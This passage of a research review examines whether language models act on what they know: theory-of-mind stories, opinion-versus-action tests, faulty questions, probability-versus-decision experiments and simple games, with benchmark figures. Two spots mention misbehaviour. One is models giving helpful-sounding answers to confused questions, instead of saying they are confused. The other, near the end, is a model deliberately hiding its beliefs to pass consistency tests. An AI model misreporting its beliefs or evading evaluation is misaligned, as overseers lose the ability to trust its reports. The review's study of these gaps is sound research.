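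Judgments seem to need more than the cue. GPT-4o scored 15.3% without help, 20.5% with the cue alone, 39.2% with written reasoning alone and 86.7% with both. If the two gains had just added up, the combined score would have been about 44%. A plausible explanation is that written reasoning tends to start from the wrong fact when there is no cue, as it did with the snake, and that a model given only the cue has very little computation in which to get from the character's knowledge to a verdict. The two cues were also in different parts of the prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

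### What a reminder adds besides the fact

A reminder puts the fact in the prompt, but it also signals that the fact matters, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's improvement from 67.0% to 96.9% therefore doesn't show that the model lacked access to the fact before.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much the signal contributes. When the models wrote out no reasoning, the awareness cue produced 57% as much improvement as the reminder on action questions for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% for Llama-3.1-405B. On judgments, it produced between 19% and 46% as much. So most of the reminder's benefit on action questions could come from pointing the model towards the character's knowledge. On judgments, having the conclusion already written down seems to matter more.

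Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, separated the two effects in a related task. In their story, a container of ice cream has a label that says "jam", but the container is transparent. Anna finds it, reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to complete "She loves eating ___". Anna can see the ice cream, so the answer is ice cream. GPT-4 gave that answer only 20% of the time. The researchers then changed the wording a little at a time:

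| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 20% |
| After reading the label, Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Adding a word for a mental act raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 56%, and stating the inference it had failed to make raised the score to 90%. Even the rise to 56% may be partly due to the content of that inference, since it is hard to visualise what is in a container without some idea of what it is. GPT-4 therefore needed the content of the missing inference as well as a hint that Anna's mind was relevant. The hint may have helped less than hints did in SimpleToM's chain-of-thought tests because Pi and colleagues had the model answer without written reasoning.

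GPT-4 treats Anna as ignorant of something she can see, which is the opposite of the models' usual mistake of treating Mary as aware of something she can't see. A general tendency to credit characters with the narrator's knowledge explains only the mistake about Mary. A competing response could explain both mistakes, if models have learned from their training text that misleading labels fool people and that mouldy food leads to complaints.

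### Whether "reasonable" is a fair question

Some of the answers that SimpleToM counts as wrong are defensible. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who can't see it invites him to a volleyball tournament. The model has to judge whether the coworker could reasonably expect William to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the awareness cue, noted that the coworker might not know about the bite. It still answered "not reasonable", reasoning that people can have many reasons to decline. The model did consider what the coworker knew, and plenty of people would agree with its answer.

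The broader objection is that "reasonable" could mean "a good idea, given the mould". The other wordings partly answer it. One offered "irresponsible" as the alternative to "reasonable", and it would be odd to call a shopper irresponsible for buying food with a defect she couldn't detect. The three models still scored no more than 30%. None of the wordings added "given what she knew", which would settle the meaning but also act as a cue. A better score could then come from either the clearer question or the hint.

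Ambiguity probably explains some of the models' wrong judgments, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, because people saw the ambiguous word without such a cue and mostly coped with it. The action questions avoid the ambiguity, so they are better evidence of a gap.

### Missing ability or unused ability

In October 2026 Saxena and colleagues tested how much of the gap they could close in three small open models. They set out two hypotheses. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to infer a person's behaviour from their beliefs. The latent-competence hypothesis is that it has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't consistently apply it.

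Besides reminders, they tried giving the model a solved example, which was an action question about the same kind of situation with its correct answer. They also tried training the model briefly on that example. Before each test question, they attached a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers, adjusted them in three steps so that the right answer became more likely, and afterwards reset them for the next question. Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows:

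| Help given | Awareness | Next action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Brief training | 99.2 | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Solved example in the prompt | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 |

Most of the improvement on actions came from the reminder, and training added 6.5 points. This seems to favour latent competence, since three small adjustments can hardly teach a model how people behave, though the help may have supplied some of what was missing. A reminder does part of the inference for the model. A solved example reveals a pattern in the test, because the right action in SimpleToM is always the one an unsuspecting person would take. A model could learn from one example to pick the ordinary action without considering what anyone knows.

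The judgment scores suggest that something like this happened. The solved example more than doubled Llama's action score but nearly halved its judgment score. Qwen-2.5-7B's action score also rose, from 50.7% to 60.5%, while its judgment score fell from 74.0% to 45.4%. A model that had started to apply its knowledge of the characters should have improved on both. Stories with informed characters would test this directly, because a model that always picked the ordinary action would get them wrong.

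Llama's poor judgments don't prove that it lacks the capacity either, because other kinds of help might have worked. GPT-4o scored 42.2% on judgment with a reminder, which might have suggested that it couldn't do the task, but a better prompt raised its score to 86.7%. Saxena and colleagues recognise both problems and leave the question open. They also tested no model with more than 20 billion weights, so they can't say whether the gap persists in the strongest models.

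Saxena and colleagues found stronger evidence of a missing ability on another test, DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes. In one example, a hotel analyst suspects some guests, learns that they were on a scavenger hunt, and later begins to suspect the staff. The model has to say how his belief changed by choosing from seven or eight answers. When the models were given a correct table of what the character believed, felt, intended and did in each scene, Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%. Even with these facts, the models usually answered wrongly, like the pupil in Ryle's puzzle who accepts every premise but doesn't draw the conclusion.

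### Two baselines for the same model

The two SimpleToM studies disagree about how well the same models do without help. Each cell gives the scores for awareness, action and judgment.

| Model | Gu and colleagues' method: the model writes "(A)" or "(B)" | Saxena and colleagues' method: the most probable option counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 / 38.5 / 54.6 | 99.4 / 28.9 / 26.2 |
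| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.4 / 25.3 / 23.4 | 83.4 / 50.7 / 74.0 |

Neither team explains the difference, but the way they scored answers is a likely cause. Gu and colleagues read the letter that the model wrote. Saxena and colleagues instead calculated how probable each option was as a continuation of the prompt and took the more probable one. An option's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments, which puts longer options at a disadvantage. For example, an option with two fragments that each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of 0.25, so it loses to a one-fragment option with a probability of 0.3. The two teams also worded their prompts differently, and Gu and colleagues used a hosted "Turbo" version of Llama.

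Differences this large make any single figure for a small model's gap unreliable. Qwen's judgment score is 53 points below its awareness score by one method and 9 points below by the other. The benefit of reminders for predicting actions is more consistent. A reminder raised Llama's action score from 38.5% to 59.8% in the first study and from 28.9% to 63.2% in the second. But its judgment score fell from 54.6% to 27.2% in the first study and rose from 26.2% to 34.0% in the second.

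### Opinions, values and textbook rules

A model can also fail to act on views it has stated. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a set of 1,225 pairs of questions. The "word" question asks for an opinion, a value or a textbook rule, and the "deed" question describes a situation and asks the model what it will do. For example, the word question might ask whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the deed question might ask the model, as a summer-camp counsellor, to choose between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

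The score is the share of pairs in which the two answers match, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 76%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 66% and Llama-2-7B-Chat 49%. All 12 models Xu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4-Turbo was most consistent on moral questions (84%) and least consistent on other values (67%), such as whether to make one's parents proud. Asking models to explain the belief behind their choice before answering made little difference. It raised GPT-4's score from 76% to 79% and lowered some weaker models' scores.

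A mismatch isn't always a contradiction. For example, one word question is about whether all children should have to finish their education before they start work. In the matching deed question, a careers adviser meets a student who is struggling at school. Suggesting training that leads to an early job counts as inconsistent with the view that they should, but someone could hold that view in general and still think this student needs something else.

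The 101 pairs on economics are closer to the Mary story, because both questions have a right answer. The first question in one pair is whether gross domestic product counts final or intermediate goods. The second describes a carmaker that buys tyres for $400 and a CD player for $500, fits them to a car and sells the car for $20,000. Only the $20,000 counts, since the price of the car already includes the parts, and a model that doesn't apply the rule will answer $20,900. GPT-4-Turbo's answers matched on 79% of the economics pairs and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 58%. A low score doesn't show which answer was wrong. A model that got every rule right and guessed at every application would score about 50%, and so would one that did the reverse. Two wrong answers also count as a match.

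Xu and colleagues found that the mismatches have different causes in different models. Models that had only learned to predict text gave the two options similar probabilities in both questions, so they had no firm view to act on, and a small change in wording could change their choice. In models with further training as assistants, the probabilities differed more between the word question and the deed question, which is closer to saying one thing and doing another.

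Xu and colleagues also trained several models to reverse their answers to one kind of question. Those answers changed readily, but answers to the other kind changed much less, and many of the changes were in the wrong direction. They take this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge guiding what a model says and the knowledge guiding what it does don't share a single space in the model. The result fits that hypothesis, but it would also occur if the training mostly taught the models which answer to give to a particular form of question.

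### Questions that have no valid answer

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied whether models use what they know about a faulty question. About 100 students supplied science questions with natural mistakes, such as false premises or missing information. The researchers tested models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged to be unanswerable. In one example, Jake holds 561 club cards from a deck that had only 543, then returns 111. The model has to say how many are now in the deck. GPT-4 answered 93. When the researchers asked it whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had more clubs than the deck had.

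The researchers tested four models in three ways: with the question alone, with a hint to explain any fault that prevented a valid answer, and with a direct request to say whether the question had such a fault. The table gives the percentage of questions in which each model recognised the fault.

| Model | Question alone | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
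| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The right-hand column has the same weakness as SimpleToM's awareness scores. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that found fault with everything would score 100%. Ahn and colleagues would need to ask the same thing about sound questions to find out how often the models wrongly call them faulty. The true gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, although GPT-4's reply about the cards shows that at least some of the recognition is real.

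The hint helped much less than the awareness cue did on SimpleToM's action questions. With the hint, Qwen2.5-72B recovered only about a third of the difference between the first and last columns. Failure to consider that a question might be faulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had recognised the fault only when asked. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. For instance, it explained enthalpy in metalworking without objecting to a claim that quenching and tempering are the same. In about 12%, it seemed to prefer a helpful-sounding answer to admitting that the question was confused.

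The last two groups may involve a competing aim more than a failure to use knowledge. A teacher who gets a muddled question often answers what the student probably meant. Ahn and colleagues count it as a failure when a model does this, even where it does no harm. One question includes an impossible "-2 moles" of magnesium and then requires the name of an unrelated compound, glucose. They gave no credit to the model that answered "glucose".

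They also tried to close the gap by training Qwen2.5-72B on its own output. For each of about 14,000 faulty questions, they collected the model's normal answer and the diagnosis it gave when asked directly. They then trained it to begin every response with a marker for either answering or diagnosing, and to continue accordingly. With no hint in the prompt, the trained model recognised 67.8% of the faults, up from 10.8%. Its scores on two standard tests of sound questions hardly changed, so it hadn't simply learned to object to everything. Training on GPT-4's responses instead raised recognition to only 42.7%. The more successful version learned only from Qwen's own answers and diagnoses, so the original model could probably already recognise many of these faults but rarely did so unless asked.

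## Experiments that compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions

Many beliefs come in degrees. Suppose a model reports that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease and must then decide whether to recommend treatment. Treatment gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not, and doing nothing scores 0. The expected gain from treatment is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points, so the model should recommend treatment to maximize its expected score.

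Treatment breaks even when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. In general, acting is worthwhile when the probability is at least loss/(gain + loss). The probability and the payoffs together determine the right choice, so the two questions clearly depend on the same fact.

If the model doesn't recommend treatment, it may have ignored its own 30% estimate, or it may have combined that estimate with preferences nobody stated. For example, if it considers an unnecessary treatment three times as bad as the points suggest, it should recommend treatment only above a probability of 3/(4 + 3), or 43%, so it is right not to recommend it at 30%. A dislike of risk could have the same effect. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences even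 when a user specifies different ones.

Recommending treatment isn't good evidence that the model used its belief either, because a model that recommended it for everyone would make the same choice. Researchers therefore need many cases with different probabilities or payoffs to see whether the choices change when they should.

### Bets against the model's own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had seven models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The questions opened after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised forecasts about them. The researchers measured each model's belief either by asking for a probability or by asking for a single letter, T or F, and calculating the probability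 the model gave each letter.

In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet according to its own estimate. The market probability of "yes" on the revenue question was 45.4%, so a "yes" bet cost 45.4 cents for each dollar it might pay out. A model that puts the probability at 55.4% should bet on "yes". If its goal is to have as much money as possible on average, it should bet the whole $100. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less as it gets richer, it should bet (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of its money, or about $18.30.

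At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its stated belief favoured, and the GPT-4o models chose the other side more often than not. The bets weren't random, because each model mostly chose the same side under both instructions about the value of money. The models also seemed to understand the task, since six of the seven always bet on the underpriced side when Pal and colleagues offered skewed odds on a fair coin.

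But the coin test would miss one likely mistake. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market gives it 20%, the model should bet that the event will happen, because the bet costs less than it is worth by the model's own estimate. A beginner might bet against the event because it probably won't happen. This mistake can't arise with a fair coin, because neither side is more likely. A model that made it on the Metaculus questions would still be using its belief, but incorrectly.

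The model may also have had a different belief when it placed the bet. The betting prompt told it to form its own estimate and let it reason first, whereas the one-letter answer to the belief question left no room for reasoning. The new estimate could easily have been on the other side of the market's odds. The betting prompt also included those odds, which the belief question didn't, but moving part of the way towards them wouldn't justify switching sides. A model that went from 30% to 25% after seeing a price of 20% should still bet on the event.

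### Changed beliefs and misapplied payoffs

A better design has the model state a probability alongside its decision. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models from Google and Alibaba. Each model was first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone. A fresh prompt then gave the same evidence with a set of payoffs, and asked for both a probability and an action. In one case, a student has taken nine courses and passed none. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary academic support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out. Support is therefore worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

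When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Larger models did hardly any better. The stated probabilities also changed when the payoffs appeared, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same. So some of the bets that Pal and colleagues counted as inconsistent may have followed from a changed belief.

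Written reasoning made the models' decisions much more consistent. When they reasoned first, three of the bigger models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases, while the others still did so in 15% to 50%. Reasoning did much less to keep the probabilities steady.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained the models on their own original probabilities, each paired with the action that follows from it. After training with written reasoning, the same three models made errors in under 2% of cases when the payoffs came in a familiar form. They did well on new subjects but less well when the payoffs were presented in a new way, such as a bet instead of an insurance decision. This suggests that the rule they learned was partly tied to the forms used in training.

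Sun and colleagues found a similar effect of reasoning in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave it records from which it could work out the true probability of an outcome, then asked separately for that probability and for decisions at nine thresholds. This let them separate the loss caused by wrong probabilities from the loss caused by decisions that don't fit the stated probabilities. Suppose treatment is warranted when the probability of disease is 30% but not when it is 10%. A model that states 30% when the true probability is 10%, and chooses treatment, has made an error in its probability, while one that correctly states 30% but decides against treatment has made an error in its decision.

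On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 lost nothing to errors when it used a medium amount of reasoning. Without reasoning it lost a lot, mainly by choosing the wrong actions. Even when given the probability, it chose the wrong action more than 10% of the time without reasoning, but reliably chose the right one with reasoning. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the missing reasoning must account for the difference. Applying a threshold probably takes more steps than the model can do when it answers immediately.

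Stated probabilities are also rough measurements. In Andrews and Sarkar (2026), *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a model estimated the chance that a share's return would fall in various ranges, answering each question in a separate session. In one particularly bad case, it gave 40.0% for one range, 38.3% for the range next to it, and 81.7% for the two combined, which should have been 78.3%. Someone who could bet at those odds would be certain to profit. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. An early version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, by Pal and colleagues, found that models also revised their probabilities badly when given new evidence, with average errors of up to 30%.

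A model whose stated probability varies this much will sometimes appear to act against its belief when it has only reported the belief imprecisely. This matters most when the probability is close to the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 20%, a change from 18% to 22% alters which decision the stated probability supports, but a change from 60% to 70% does not.

### Penalties that don't change the decision

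Imprecise reports can't easily explain the results of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which models could decline to answer difficult exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. By the threshold formula, a model should answer at a penalty of 10 only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure, and at a penalty of 100 only if it is at least 99% sure.

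The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% under penalties of 10 or more, and its decisions agreed with its stated confidence 19% of the time. Across the ten models in the study, agreement ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference, unlike the awareness cue in SimpleToM.

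A strong habit of answering exam questions, which the penalty in the prompt does little to weaken, is a more plausible explanation for this behaviour than an unstated preference for answering. At a confidence of 50% and a penalty of 100, answering loses 49.5 points on average. A model that knowingly accepted this loss would have to value giving an answer as much as getting about 50 questions right.

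Wang and colleagues also applied the formula themselves to the models' stated confidence, and had the models decline whenever that confidence was too low. GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They take such gains as evidence that the stated confidence contains useful information that the models don't act on. The gains are weak evidence of this, because any rule that made the models decline more often would have raised their scores. A model that declined every question would score 0, and none of the ten models scored that high even with the formula.

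### Allowing for unknown preferences

Researchers can avoid the problem of unstated preferences by testing only whether choices change in the right direction. Pal and colleagues did this in two further experiments. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A cautious model may search even at 80% confidence while another searches only at 30%, but both should search more often when they are less confident. The models generally did, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was none.

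In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should stick to its answer more often when it is more confident. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, so general ability doesn't guarantee consistency.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that a model's choices must meet if it really holds the beliefs it states, whatever its preferences are. The conditions allow for some randomness, since even a sensible decision-maker doesn't always choose the same way.

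If a model's stated probability sums up everything it is going on, its choice must carry no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. The patients it diagnoses as ill should then turn out to be ill no more often than the rest. Its preferences may make it more or less willing to diagnose at 30%, and chance may affect individual decisions, but neither depends on who is actually ill. If half of the patients it diagnoses are ill and only a tenth of the others are, its choices must reflect something that the 30% left out.

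The other condition is that the model's choices must shift in order as its stated belief rises. With two options, this means the model should diagnose the disease at least as often at 60% as at 30%. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and deferrals may first rise and then fall. They therefore give each option a value for how much better it is when the disease is present than when it is absent, and check whether the average value of the model's choices rises with its stated belief. Suppose "no disease" has a value of 0, deferring 0.5 and "disease" 1. If the model chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time at one level of belief, the average is 0.2. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% at the next level up, the average is 0.35, so the condition is met. Since nobody knows the model's actual values, a program searches for any set that makes the average rise at every step. If there is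 none, the choices fail the condition.

The two conditions test for different failures. A model that stated random probabilities and made random choices would satisfy the first condition, because its choices would carry no information about anything. It would fail the second, because its choices wouldn't shift as its stated belief rose. A model could also satisfy the second condition and fail the first if its choices shifted consistently with its stated belief but were based on a more precise estimate than the one it stated.

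The two conditions are necessary because any near-rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs would meet them. Yamin and colleagues also prove that together they are sufficient. Whenever both hold, a near-rational decision-maker who truly held those beliefs could, with some set of preferences and some pattern of randomness, produce exactly the same statements and choices. Further analysis of the same data therefore couldn't show that the model doesn't hold the beliefs it states.

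### What sixteen tests found

Yamin and colleagues tested four model setups (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four medical tasks, for 16 combinations. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models gave their probabilities and diagnoses in separate contexts, so that stating a number couldn't influence the decision.

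All 16 combinations failed the first condition, because the choices carried information about the disease that the stated probabilities didn't. The researchers measured how much by predicting who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's choice together. The table gives the average reduction in prediction error from adding the choice, and the number of tasks on which each model's choices shifted in order.

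| Model | Reduction in error | Clearly in order | No clear shift, but no violation | Out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the choice did not clearly improve prediction in half of the 16 combinations. Adding Llama's choices about diabetes improved it the most, by about 30%. Choices were clearly in order in nine combinations and out of order in one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever.

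These failures are the opposite of the one in the Mary story. The models' choices reveal more than their reports do, which is closer to using knowledge without reporting it. Even a model with excellent medical judgment would fail if it reported that judgment as a number too crude to capture it.

But it isn't certain that the extra information is a belief. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for both older and younger patients but diagnoses the older ones more readily, and the older ones are ill more often. The model may believe that older patients are more likely to be ill, or it may have a stronger preference for avoiding missed diagnoses in older people. Both explanations predict the same choices. Yamin and colleagues assume that preferences depend only on the action and the disease, so they attribute any such difference between patients to belief. Without some assumption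 like this, they couldn't use the model's decisions to test whether its stated probabilities match its beliefs.

The study also separates two of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, coherence and use. The models' probabilities often broke the laws of probability when the researchers split a question into parts. Models that did well on the tests of choice weren't reliably more coherent. A model can evidently act in line with its stated beliefs even when those beliefs aren't fully coherent.

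### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assume that each answer a model gives is a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief. They test whether a single degree of belief per case can predict everything the model says and does about that case. This applies interpretationism, which justifies attributing a belief by how well it predicts behaviour.

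The experiments used 500 cases in each of three areas. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. In three of them, it stated how likely the event was, in different formats. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

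Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One set uses the payoffs from the start of this section:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Bet: accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not.
- Costs: decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

Anyone who just wants the best average result should use a threshold of 20% in all three. The other sets are built the same way, with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

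Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. A single degree of belief for each case predicted about as well as two underlying numbers.

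For the best models, a single stated probability predicted choices more than 90% as well as all the other answers combined. Asking a capable model for a number is therefore a good way to measure the belief that predicts its choices. This works poorly with weak models, whose choices are also harder to predict from anything else they say.

A model can have high concordance and still act at the wrong threshold. For example, a model that accepted bets only when it was at least 40% sure would have perfect concordance, but it would refuse a bet worth taking on a patient with a 30% chance of disease. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the thresholds that the models actually used. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet than when it was presented as a threshold or a set of costs. These differences, called framing effects, also occur in people.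 They were mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder present in detail, and its thresholds were also the closest to the instructions.

A model's belief also depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two prompts about the same patient can therefore lead to different beliefs, and a decision based on one will sometimes conflict with a probability based on the other. Any experiment that asks for the decision and the probability in separate contexts will count some of these conflicts as failures to act on a belief.

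### A broken link or a noisy one

These results support two interpretations. In the first, models state sensible probabilities but then choose on some other basis. Wang and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and the bets that Pal and colleagues recorded also support it. In the second, a model's stated probabilities and its decisions both reflect the same degree of belief, but with noise that shrinks as models become more capable.

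The noisy link better describes capable models that reason before making a single decision with clear payoffs. It accounts for Smolin and Wilder's predictions, the small failures of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5.5's flawless choices on simple problems. It can also explain some of the evidence for a broken link. Most of the models in the betting experiment date from 2024, their beliefs may have changed between prompts, and some may have reported their beliefs accurately but been unable to work out the right bet.

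Something other than capability may explain why stronger models' decisions match their stated probabilities more closely, though. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all told the models to reason first, and the strongest models may have benefited more from doing so. Among the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested, size made little difference until the models wrote out their reasoning. Pal and colleagues found that models that did better on a task tended to be more consistent, but the relationship was moderate, and accurate confidence levels barely helped.

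Random errors can't explain the exam results either, because they would make a model decline some questions it should answer and answer some it should decline. The models in the study by Wang and colleagues, including two that reasoned at length, almost always erred towards answering. A model may connect belief and action well when choosing whether to treat, but badly when it can decline to answer.

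There is also evidence that training can change a model's stated probabilities without changing its decisions, and vice versa. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding models only for accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions, while rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but not the probabilities. Xu and colleagues found much the same with opinions and choices. If models based every decision on the probability they report, correcting that probability should have corrected more of the decisions.

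All of these experiments use only what models write, which limits what they can establish about causes. A model could work out its probability and its decision separately from the same evidence, and one number would still predict both, just as two doctors who read the same chart tend to agree without consulting each other. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate pieces of reasoning partly addresses this, because a model's probabilities predicted its decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning. The two therefore share more than the facts of the case, though each could still depend on that reasoning independently.

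Outputs also cannot rule out deliberate misreporting. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough model could pass both of their tests while hiding what it believes. Testing Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires an intervention inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered activations linked to confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. A model may therefore act on an internal confidence that differs from the number it states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the models that kept answering.

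## Models acting in games, agent tasks and clinical cases

A model that places a single bet never learns the outcome. In a game or a longer task, it sees the result of each move and can change course, so one unlucky answer is less likely to explain a failure. But more things can go wrong, and researchers often have to judge what a model knew from what it happened to write.

### Predicting a partner and playing against one

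Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide theory of mind into literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Researchers usually assume that a person who predicts another player's move will use that prediction when choosing their own. Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this about language models. By their definitions, even SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do tests literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts her behaviour and doesn't have to adapt its own to her.

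To test the two abilities separately, the researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that made the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, always playing paper earns 1 point a round. The researchers measured each model's regret, which is how much less it earned per round than the best replies would have. A model that ignored the program's moves and played each move a third of the time would average 0 points a round, so its regret would be 1.

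They also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what their regret would have been if they had always played the best reply to their own predictions. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, predicted 96.7% of the moves correctly. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.050 and it would have scored about 95 points over the 100 rounds. Its actual regret was 0.542, so it scored only about 46. Llama-2 70B predicted equally well but had a regret of 0.971, hardly better than if it had ignored its partner. A simple program that learns from past moves and their results had a regret of 0.083.

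Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often makes sense against a skilled opponent, who can't exploit a player with no pattern. Models may have learned this strategy from their training text and may follow it even when they can predict the opponent's next move. But Mixtral had a similar gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any one round by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Betrayal is both the safe strategy and the best reply to a partner who never changes, so caution can't explain that gap. Reluctance to betray a partner might explain it, but not the failure to win at rock, paper, scissors.

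The size of the gap depends heavily on the format, and the same model can play worse than it predicts in one format and better in another. For the figures above, Riemer and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to each move. When they instead put both tasks to Mixtral as questions, it predicted only 59.6% of the moves correctly. With a chain of thought, it predicted 33.5%, no better than guessing, yet its regret was 0.648, lower than the 0.998 it would have had by acting on its predictions.

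### When the prediction is already in the prompt

Reminders greatly improved models' predictions about Mary. Riemer and colleagues tried something similar. They had Mixtral predict the partner's move, then put that prediction in the prompt before Mixtral chose its own move. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time, but Mixtral still had a regret of 0.643. The researchers then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the partner's next move. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible. The simple program still did better, although it had to learn the partner's habit itself.

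Llama-3 already had the fact, so it must have had trouble working out the best reply from it. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the long prompt, with its payoffs and record of past rounds, was hard to reason over. In rock, paper, scissors, Llama-3's regret fell further, to 0.103, when they removed the payoffs, even though the payoffs determine the best reply.

van Duijn and colleagues see more support for the idea that models have the ability but don't use it unprompted. They cite work by Akata and colleagues on a game in which the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. GPT-4 learned to take turns with its partner only when it first predicted the partner's move. The same kind of prompt didn't close the gap for the open models that Riemer and colleagues tested, so its success may depend on how well a model can work out a reply once it has a prediction.

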